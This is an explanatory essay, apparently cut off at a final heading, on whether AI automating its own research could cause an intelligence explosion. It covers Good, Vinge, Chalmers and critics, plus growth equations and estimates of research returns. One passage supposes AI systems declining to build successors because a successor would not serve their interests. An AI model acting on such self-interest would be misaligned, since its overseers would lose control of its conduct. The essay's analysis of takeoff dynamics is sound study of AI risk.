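# Is an intelligence explosion plausible, and is its distance measured in breakthroughs or in years?

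## What an intelligence explosion would be, and what "near" means

An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence that would begin once AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. The idea rests on a loop. Building AI takes intelligence, so a system that is good enough at the work can help to build a more capable successor, which can then do the same work better or faster. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The leading AI companies are, however, trying to automate their own research and development (R&D), and AI systems already write most of the code inside those companies, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

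### Good's machine

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

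Good complained that clever people kept missing this. His example was B. V. Bowden, who told British television viewers in August 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability wouldn't be worth the money. But he guessed that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for about twice as much.

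Good (1959) had sketched the explosion six years earlier, in an IBM research report on artificial neurons. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design an even better one. He also guessed that a really useful artificial brain might arrive in 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. On the next page he described the approach without giving a date. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came close to a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many.

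Good's dates were wrong, and so was his 1965 forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. AI systems became useful long before they could take over AI research. Good had hoped for such a long transition, to give people time to adapt, but did not expect it. This weakens the idea of a critical size, but people still dispute whether there is a critical point further on, past which things move very fast.

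### Singularity

The word "singularity" has a separate history. In *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage does not mention thinking machines, and it is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers have printed it as a quotation from von Neumann.

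The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea in a talk for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which we would have to discard our existing models of the world. AI was one route to it, but he also thought that computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

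Most people know the word "Singularity" from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who uses it more broadly still. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their machines, and he dates the Singularity to around 2045 by extending long-run trends, above all the falling price of computing power. He calls the word a metaphor, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he explains that he does not expect rates of change to become infinite.

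Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly. In the equations relevant here, it means a point at which a curve reaches infinity at a finite time. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term this way in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), though he is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity. Such a curve may still describe progress well for a while, perhaps through an enormous rise in ability, until progress meets some limit.

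### Four different claims

With these histories in view, it is easier to keep apart four things that people often treat as one.

Whether an AI surpasses people depends on its level of ability, not on how fast it improves. A system could outdo every human researcher and still improve slowly if the remaining improvements were hard enough to find.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. Ord uses the term whether people do almost all of the work or none of it, and even if the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, it has already begun. In 2022 researchers used an AI system to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's time, and AI systems now help to write the code for new AI systems.

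Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Recursive self-improvement can fall well short of this. If AI assistance doubled the speed of research and the speed then stayed there, the gain would matter a good deal, but progress would not keep accelerating.

An intelligence explosion does not require a mathematical singularity, where a curve goes to infinity. If AI progress ran at ten times its present speed, a year's worth of today's advances would take about five weeks. That would meet Chan and colleagues' definition, though the rate would still be finite. So the argument that nothing can grow to infinity does not count against an intelligence explosion. Critics and enthusiasts can confuse infinite growth with an intelligence explosion because people use the word "singularity"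 for both.

### How developers make a language model

To see how AI could speed up its own development, we need to know roughly what that development involves. Today's leading AI systems are built around a large language model, a neural network with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers make it in two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, much of it from the internet, and the network repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the network has learned grammar, facts, a good deal of programming and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict text. Developers track the average error, called the pretraining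 loss, where lower is better.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task many times, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a piece of software. A program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's settings to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Chan and colleagues credit it with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and they point out that AI research suits the method fairly well. An AI system can change a training procedure, run it, and measure whether the result improved. Biology experiments give slower and noisier feedback.

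All of this consumes compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and operate the finished product. Operation matters to the argument because a company can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about half a million tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a margin of error from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that the leading companies now employ.

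The sum assumes AI systems that match top human researchers and cost no more to run than today's. Headcount is also a poor measure of discoveries, because twenty million researchers would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips to run their experiments. Still, the sum shows why people who take the explosion seriously care so much about when AI can do the whole job: the workforce would then grow much faster than the few per cent a year typical of human professions.

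Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute, or more performance from the same compute. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every four and a half months. At that rate, a model that took 100 units of compute to train would take 25 units nine months later. The developer can use the saved compute to train a more capable model. Related improvements reduce the compute needed to run finished models, so the same chips can run more copies.

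Existing theory handles growth in the number of AI workers much better than growth in their intelligence. Many recent mathematical models include only gains in efficiency, and hence in the number of workers, because nobody has a good scale for intelligence. Ord observes that these models really describe a "labour explosion". He treats it as something like a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that brought larger gains.

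### Three loops, and why software is the fastest

AI can feed back into its own development in three ways. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and code, which produce better AI systems on existing chips. In the chip-design loop, AI systems help engineers design faster chips, which developers use to train and run better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI helps to make more chips, either by doing factory work through robots or by earning the money that pays for factories. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains how earnings could drive this last loop. A chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of a skilled office worker might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, which would give investors a strong reason to pay for more chips. The number of AI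 chips made each year already doubles roughly every year.

The loops differ in how long one cycle takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Manufacturing a new chip design takes years, and so does building a new factory. A software improvement needs no new equipment, so a company can use a better AI system for the next round of research almost as soon as it exists. The software loop still has delays, since Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can last three months or more. But developers can also improve an existing model by training it further or giving it better tools.

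Earlier writers mostly thought about hardware. Good pictured a machine that would improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new parts, and Vinge based his dates largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. Recent work has turned to the possibility of a software-driven explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stayed fixed. This changes what "near" could mean, because a software-driven explosion could start inside a company with little visible change from the outside, without the warning that building new factories would give.

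### Near to what, and in what units

Is an intelligence explosion plausible, given everything that might slow the loop down? If so, should we measure its distance in years or in breakthroughs?

A useful endpoint for measuring the distance to an intelligence explosion is the point at which AI systems are sufficient to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues adopt this threshold from recent work in economics. It is more useful than AI that helps with research, which already exists, or a transformed world, which is too late a marker. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that AI had not reached the threshold but that the newest systems were probably getting close.

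Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all gave dates, which most people want and anyone can check later. But a date taken from a trend assumes that progress will continue at roughly its past rate or speed up in some regular way, and Vinge and Kurzweil both give reasons to doubt this. Vinge thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible for it. Kurzweil, who has kept to 2045 for two decades, says that AI's breakthroughs in games, essay-writing and bar exams came sooner than even experts expected.

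The alternative is to ask which advances are still missing. A breakthrough here means a new method that lifts performance well above the earlier trend or makes a new kind of task possible. If only a few such engineering breakthroughs separate today's systems from the threshold, a single unexpected one can take years off a forecast. But if breakthroughs arrive at a fairly steady rate as companies add researchers and compute, years are still a good measure of the distance.

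## The philosophical argument for an explosion and the objections to it

Good needed only three sentences to argue for an intelligence explosion, and he thought the conclusion beyond question. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument as a list of premises, so that people who reject the conclusion can say which premise they think is false. In slightly simplified form:

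1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as the average human.
2. Once there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Once there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He personally thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it by 2040. He qualified every line of his argument with "absent defeaters", to cover wars, bans and anything else that might stop people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems.

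### Up to human level and past it

Chalmers had two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to manage it faster. He admitted that every route to AI had proved surprisingly hard, and that the pioneers of each method had tended to promise too much.

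Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a machine could behave just as we do and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoided this objection by measuring intelligence purely by what a system does. That seems right here, because if a program can do AI research, the feedback loop can run whether or not the program understands anything in Searle's sense.

Getting past human level depends on how the first human-level AI is made. Chalmers asked whether the method is "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving. Simulating a brain may have the same drawback, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning was much more promising, since whoever built an AI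 that way could probably soon improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's language models come from machine learning, and developers have kept improving them in both ways, so this premise looks safer now than it did in 2010.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument gets to superintelligence by repeating one step. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than they are. It should be better at designing AI than they are, so it can build a system 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same again. If every system improves on the last by 10%, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

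The argument assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Larger increases would also be enough, but smaller ones might not. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a limit about 21% above the starting point, so the series never reaches superintelligence, even though every system in it is more intelligent than its designer, as Good imagined.

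Chalmers needed the thesis to hold for only one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Still, he considered it the most promising place for an opponent to attack. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he expressed mild disappointment that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on the thesis.

Even if the thesis is true, progress could be slow. Forty-nine generations at ten years each would take nearly five centuries. Chalmers therefore added that systems beyond human level would probably run on much faster hardware than brains, which would shorten the later steps. He also described a separate "speed explosion", an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose processor designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling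 takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the series early, but even a few doublings would have a dramatic effect.

Intelligence could grow enormously without a speed explosion, which could itself happen without any gain in intelligence. Compressing years of AI advances into months requires both large enough gains and short enough improvement cycles. Chalmers's premises support the large gains much more directly than the short cycles.

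### What could stop a system that is able to go on

Chalmers's defeaters are either situational or motivational. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters come from a lack of will. People may not want to build such systems, or governments may forbid it. AI systems might also decline to build their successors, either because people designed them to decline or because they conclude that a successor would not be in their interests.

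Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. He asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the American government might try to prevent an explosion. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then get there first.

Defeaters are no objection to the argument itself, because an explosion that people decide to prevent is still possible. The objections that matter more here concern whether any ability builds on itself in the way Chalmers's argument requires, and by how much.

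### If intelligence is not one quantity

The argument assumes that intelligence is a quantity, so that one system can have 10% more of it than another. Many people doubt this. The AI researcher François Chollet denies that general intelligence exists at all, according to a summary of his views that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

Chalmers had a good answer, which is that the argument needs only an ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, whether or not anyone calls it intelligence. Programming might be such an ability. If people can write programs that are better programmers than they are, and those programs can write better programmers still, then programming ability will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, accepts the point. In an interview recorded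 in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he suggested combining a hundred reasoning tests and benchmarks. If AI scores on those rose far above the human level, it would not be very reassuring to hear that the tests didn't measure intelligence.

Chalmers's answer is incomplete, because other abilities may not rise with the one that explodes. He thought science was more likely to improve along with it than happiness was. An explosion confined to AI research would still be an explosion, but it might change the rest of the world less than people expect.

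The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) also pointed out, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers conceded this and restricted his argument to measures that roughly match our intuitive judgements of intelligence.

The choice of scale affects how one reads the evidence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than the resources behind it. One of his examples is that computing power applied to chess and Go has grown exponentially while the programs' Elo ratings have risen only linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

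Thorstad's other examples, such as weather forecasting, don't have this flaw. He also reasonably asks people who equate intelligence with hardware whether computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, when the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by about that factor.

### Being clever and building something cleverer

Walsh expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that an intelligence explosion would follow. He gave six arguments, and one of those he rated highest is that doing a task well differs from being able to improve one's ability to do it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come, with difficulty, from human researchers and not from any speech recogniser. People likewise find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning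 in general.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) went through all six arguments and called this one probably the strongest. He had made similar objections two years earlier. He replied that a system superior to people in every domain would also be superior in AI research. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show how much such a system could achieve.

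A better reply is that AI can already work on the learning process itself. In 2016, the year of Walsh's paper, researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms, the procedures that adjust a neural network's settings during training. Ord lists this among several early cases of AI contributing to its own development, and by 2026 the list included AI systems that run experiments to improve other AI systems. Walsh's comparison with people also has a weakness, because people can't open up their brains and change how they learn, whereas software can be copied and edited. His objection now casts doubt only on how large the improvements will be.

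Two more of Walsh's arguments seem weaker. One is that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. Yampolskiy answered that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game, but that claim is hard to check. The dog is the wrong comparison because the self-improvement loop starts with systems that can already do AI research, and a researcher who thinks ten times faster gets more done, at least until the speed of experiments becomes the limit.

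Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be a tipping point, since Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are nothing special. Yampolskiy replied by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, which roughly equates what a person could compute by following rules, given unlimited time and paper, with what a computer could. That doesn't help much, because an explosion depends on what researchers can do in limited time. A more direct answer is that the tipping point is the ability to do AI research, and people are the ones who have been doing it. Chalmers noted that a system well below human level overall could start the process if it had that ability. Walsh allowed that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point.

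### Brains and their surroundings

Chollet's best-known attack on the idea is his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He observes that billions of human brains have existed and none, on its own, has designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He thinks this is because intelligence depends on its situation. A brain works as one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and he holds that our environment limits our intelligence more than our brains do. On this view, most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, and a much better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them.

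His observation about single brains is true, but nobody expects one brain to build AI alone. Large teams build it now, and a company with human-level AI could run millions of copies. It is less clear whether the copies would make a good team. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discussed this with a reader of *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), his and Tom Davidson's reply to critics such as Thorstad. Kirk-Giannini imagined a laboratory that could copy Ava, one of its most talented researchers. A laboratory that hires more people has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy would be as good as Ava. The reader objected that the copies would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science often advances through fierce disagreement. Kirk-Giannini's point and the reader's both seem right, and together they suggest that extra copies would help a great deal at first and less later.

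Chollet's claim that civilisation stores most of our intelligence can also support the case for an explosion, because pretraining gives language models a good part of that store from the start. Thorstad finds this kind of argument unconvincing, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and it has taken us only so far. But no human being has read the whole library, so our progress with it may be a poor guide to what a system trained on much of it could do. A dog would also learn nothing from the books in a library, which suggests that surroundings aren't enough without the right sort of brain.

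In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet gave a version of his argument that is harder to answer. He called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This claim is about what usually happens, so it is much weaker than the title of his essay. It also leaves open when the bottleneck would start to matter. If a chip shortage halted the acceleration only after AI research had sped up tenfold, it would come too late to prevent an explosion.

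### When good ideas run out

Everyone agrees that intelligence has limits. Walsh mentioned the speed of light and the mathematical problems that no computer can solve. Such limits don't matter much unless they are close to the human level, since a system could outdo every human scientist without solving any of those problems. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought our species close to the upper limit of intelligence. Walsh agreed that there is no reason to think it had, but he saw little reason to put the limit far beyond us either.

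Diminishing returns are a more serious worry, because they could end an explosion long before any law of physics did. Walsh gave the example of a system that improves itself forever but never doubles its original intelligence, because each improvement is half the size of the last. Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That is correct, but the series needs 12,367 terms just to pass 10. If each term stood for one generation of AI, and generations didn't get much shorter, growth would be too slow to call an explosion.

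Thorstad makes the fullest case for diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, and later catches take longer and longer. In drug research, each billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chollet likewise points out that science absorbs more and more effort without progressing any faster. Thorstad grants that AI systems might have some advantages as researchers, such as being able to keep more knowledge in mind. But he argues that the remaining problems are themselves harder, so better researchers will also face diminishing returns.

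Thorstad also found very little evidence in Chalmers's work for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had written that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to the result. His example was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, which counts against a thesis that ties design ability to intelligence. The criticism seems correct. Chalmers showed what an explosion would require, but he gave little reason to think the requirement would hold for many generations.

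The best reply to Thorstad is that AI progress can increase the number of researchers, even though ideas get harder to find. A new drug can't do research, so drug companies had to find their extra researchers and money elsewhere. But a discovery that makes AI more efficient lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Ord's equations show that progress in such a loop can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. So the evidence from drugs and from science in general can't settle whether an explosion is plausible, though it does show that the workforce would have to grow a lot to offset the rising difficulty.

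Thorstad is also cautious because fast growth often ends. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of world population and projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good warning against assuming that a growth trend will continue. But population also rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, so although its growth was bound to end, it changed the world a great deal first.

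### Impossible, unlikely or merely slower

To rule out an intelligence explosion, a critic would have to show that AI can't do AI research, that human researchers are already near the limit of what any system could achieve, or that returns must always shrink too fast for progress to speed up much. AI systems already do some of the research, and there is little reason to think that people are near that limit. As for returns, Thorstad says that his reasons don't make the singularity hypothesis physically impossible. He argues that it is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced the extraordinary evidence it needs.

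How extraordinary the claim is depends on the version. Thorstad disputes the version in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He cites a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Chan and colleagues' definition is much easier to meet. A tenfold jump in speed that lasted a year or two would satisfy it, though it would not be the accelerating growth that Thorstad disputes.

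Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad objects in the Into AI Safety interview that the weak hypothesis is an entirely different claim, and that people use the word "weak" to back away from what they used to say. He has a point about the history, since Good and Chalmers did predict machines far more capable than us. But the weaker claim still deserves consideration on its merits, and most of Thorstad's objections have less force against it. Good ideas may well become too hard to find before AI is a thousand times better than people at research, but AI could still speed up research tenfold first.

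Argument alone cannot settle the size of the returns. Suppose AI doubles the amount of useful research that goes into its successor. If the successor is good enough to double that amount again in less time, progress takes off. If each successor instead adds only half as much as the one before, progress gets a boost and then settles down. Both scenarios are consistent, and both fit Good's remark that a better designer could build a better machine. Choosing between them requires measuring how much a given amount of research still improves AI.

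## Growth equations: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Suppose an AI system can do all the work of AI research, and this work consists of writing papers. The available chips can run one copy of the system, which writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have improved the software enough for the same chips to run two copies. Good ideas then get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If each takes three times as many, the two copies need three months to write the next six papers, and the four copies that follow need four and a half months to write the next eighteen, so progress fades. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. If that pattern could continue forever, the number of copies would become infinite eight months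 after the start.

The example comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, and the outcome depends on how much harder. Since the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

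### The standard model

Several recent models of the loop, as Ord explains, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = k × L^a × A^(1−b)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent a allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but if a is 0.75, it multiplies progress by only about 1.7. The exponent b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

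Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is what people usually mean by the pace of progress:

growth rate = k × L^a ÷ A^b

If L stays the same and b is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises, so a field can keep up its pace only by adding researchers. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress, according to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence.

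Now suppose that AI supplies all the labour. If A measures how efficiently chips run AI researchers, then the number of researchers is L = C × A, where C is the stock of compute, which stays fixed. Putting this into the two equations gives:

dA/dt = k × C^a × A^(1+a−b)

growth rate = k × C^a × A^(a−b)

The growth rate now rises with A whenever a is greater than b. The usual measure is the ratio r = a/b, called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more than enough researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next one, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

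Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + a − b, whereas here r always means the ratio a/b. His r exceeds 1 exactly when a/b does, but the two values generally differ. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

When efficiency and research effort are both growing steadily, the ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. This makes it possible to estimate r while people still do the research.

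It also helps assess Thorstad's argument that good ideas run out. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that r for computer hardware has historically been about 7, meaning that the cost of computing halved about seven times whenever cumulative research spending doubled. They suspect this is somewhat too high, but r was probably still far above 1 even as chips became harder to improve. No explosion followed because chips, like drugs, did no research themselves. Evidence that ideas get harder to find therefore shows only that b is above zero, not whether r is below 1.

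### Two worked examples

If a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, then r is 1.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, so the next doubling takes about 0.84 times as long. The total time for all the doublings is 1 + 0.84 + 0.71 + 0.59 and so on, or about 6.3 times the length of the first. If the first doubling took six months, A would reach infinity after a little more than three years.

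If the two values are swapped, a is 0.5, b is 0.75 and r is about 0.67. Each doubling then takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before. A stays finite at every date, and its growth rate falls toward zero.

The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first in real data. If the first doubling takes six months in both, the next takes about five months in the first case and seven in the second. But ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 31 months in the first case and more than 12 years in the second.

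Fading progress can still be fast. In the second example, A eventually grows as the fourth power of time, so it never stops rising. The starting speed also matters a great deal. Eth and Davidson guess that the arrival of a huge automated workforce might cut software's doubling time from about six months to a month or two. If the doubling time fell to one month and r were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the last, yet software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that, very roughly, with the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. With the same start and an r of 3, the next doublings would take 19 days, then 12, then less than 8.

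The value of r determines whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation, but not its initial speed. A large enough jump in speed at that point could compress years of advances into months even if r were a little below 1, though the pace would then decline.

### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Ord examines when a growth model produces an infinite result. In the standard model, faster-than-exponential growth always leads to a vertical asymptote, a mathematical singularity. He shows that this is not true of some other equations.

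Ord's simplest case is dA/dt = A × log(A). A eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations produces this kind of growth if improvement is continuous.

The range becomes much wider if improvement comes in rounds, with an AI system having to build a successor or change itself before the better version can start the next round. If every round takes a fixed time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the gains become. For example, dA/dt = A² leads to infinity at a finite date, but if a system instead adds A² to its ability once per round, its ability grows as an exponential of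 an exponential and remains finite at every date.

Growth reaches an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Halving it every time is fast enough, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. That is why Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which faster computers speed up their own designers, reaches infinity in four years. But if the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no asymptote.

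Ord proves that an asymptote requires both this shrinking of the generation time and an ability that grows without limit. The size of each gain matters surprisingly little. If the generations shorten fast enough, even gains that get smaller each time can produce an asymptote, provided that their sum has no limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades, and designing a better pretraining process might take months. AI can take just seconds to improve a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, but improving the scaffold without changing the model would probably soon stop helping. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the generations, settle into a very fast exponential when they could get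 no shorter, and level off as the systems neared some limit.

This makes an explosion less extreme than the simplest equation suggests, but no less plausible. It also limits what measurements can show. If an index of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but that pattern alone would not lead to an asymptote. Returns measured over a limited range also can't settle what will happen beyond it. Ord treats a measurement above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and one below it as some evidence against. Near the threshold, small measurement errors could completely change the forecast.

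### Estimating r

Estimating r requires two growth rates. When the pace of progress is steady, L^a and A^b must grow equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency quadruples in the time research effort doubles, r is 2.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made estimates of this kind for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They took efficiency from existing estimates of how fast each field's software had improved, and measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, on the assumption that more papers meant more research. They used Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values as well as a central one.

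The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. Chan and colleagues report wide 90% ranges. The range for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, with its low end just above the threshold. The ranges for the other two fields were about 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so the data are consistent with either acceleration or fading.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe much to computer vision research. They had only an average rate for software progress, so they had to assume it was steady, though the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up. Chan and colleagues add that these estimates of r use training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of finished models.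 Nobody knows whether research effort has the same returns for both kinds of efficiency.

Eth and Davidson drew on a wider range of fields, using earlier estimates from Epoch AI. The central values of r were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. These figures leave out the improvements developers make to models after pretraining, and the fact that better software lets AI do new things as well as do existing things more efficiently. Eth and Davidson thought that accounting for each might raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess was roughly 1 to 4. The upper part of that range is based more on their judgement than on measurement.

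The equation itself may also fail at the speeds in question. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. As Ho and Whitfill point out, it puts no limit on how much research people can do at once, so enough researchers would finish everything almost immediately. In reality, they would have to wait for experimental results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much adding researchers can help. This version is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

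### How soon progress would be ten times faster

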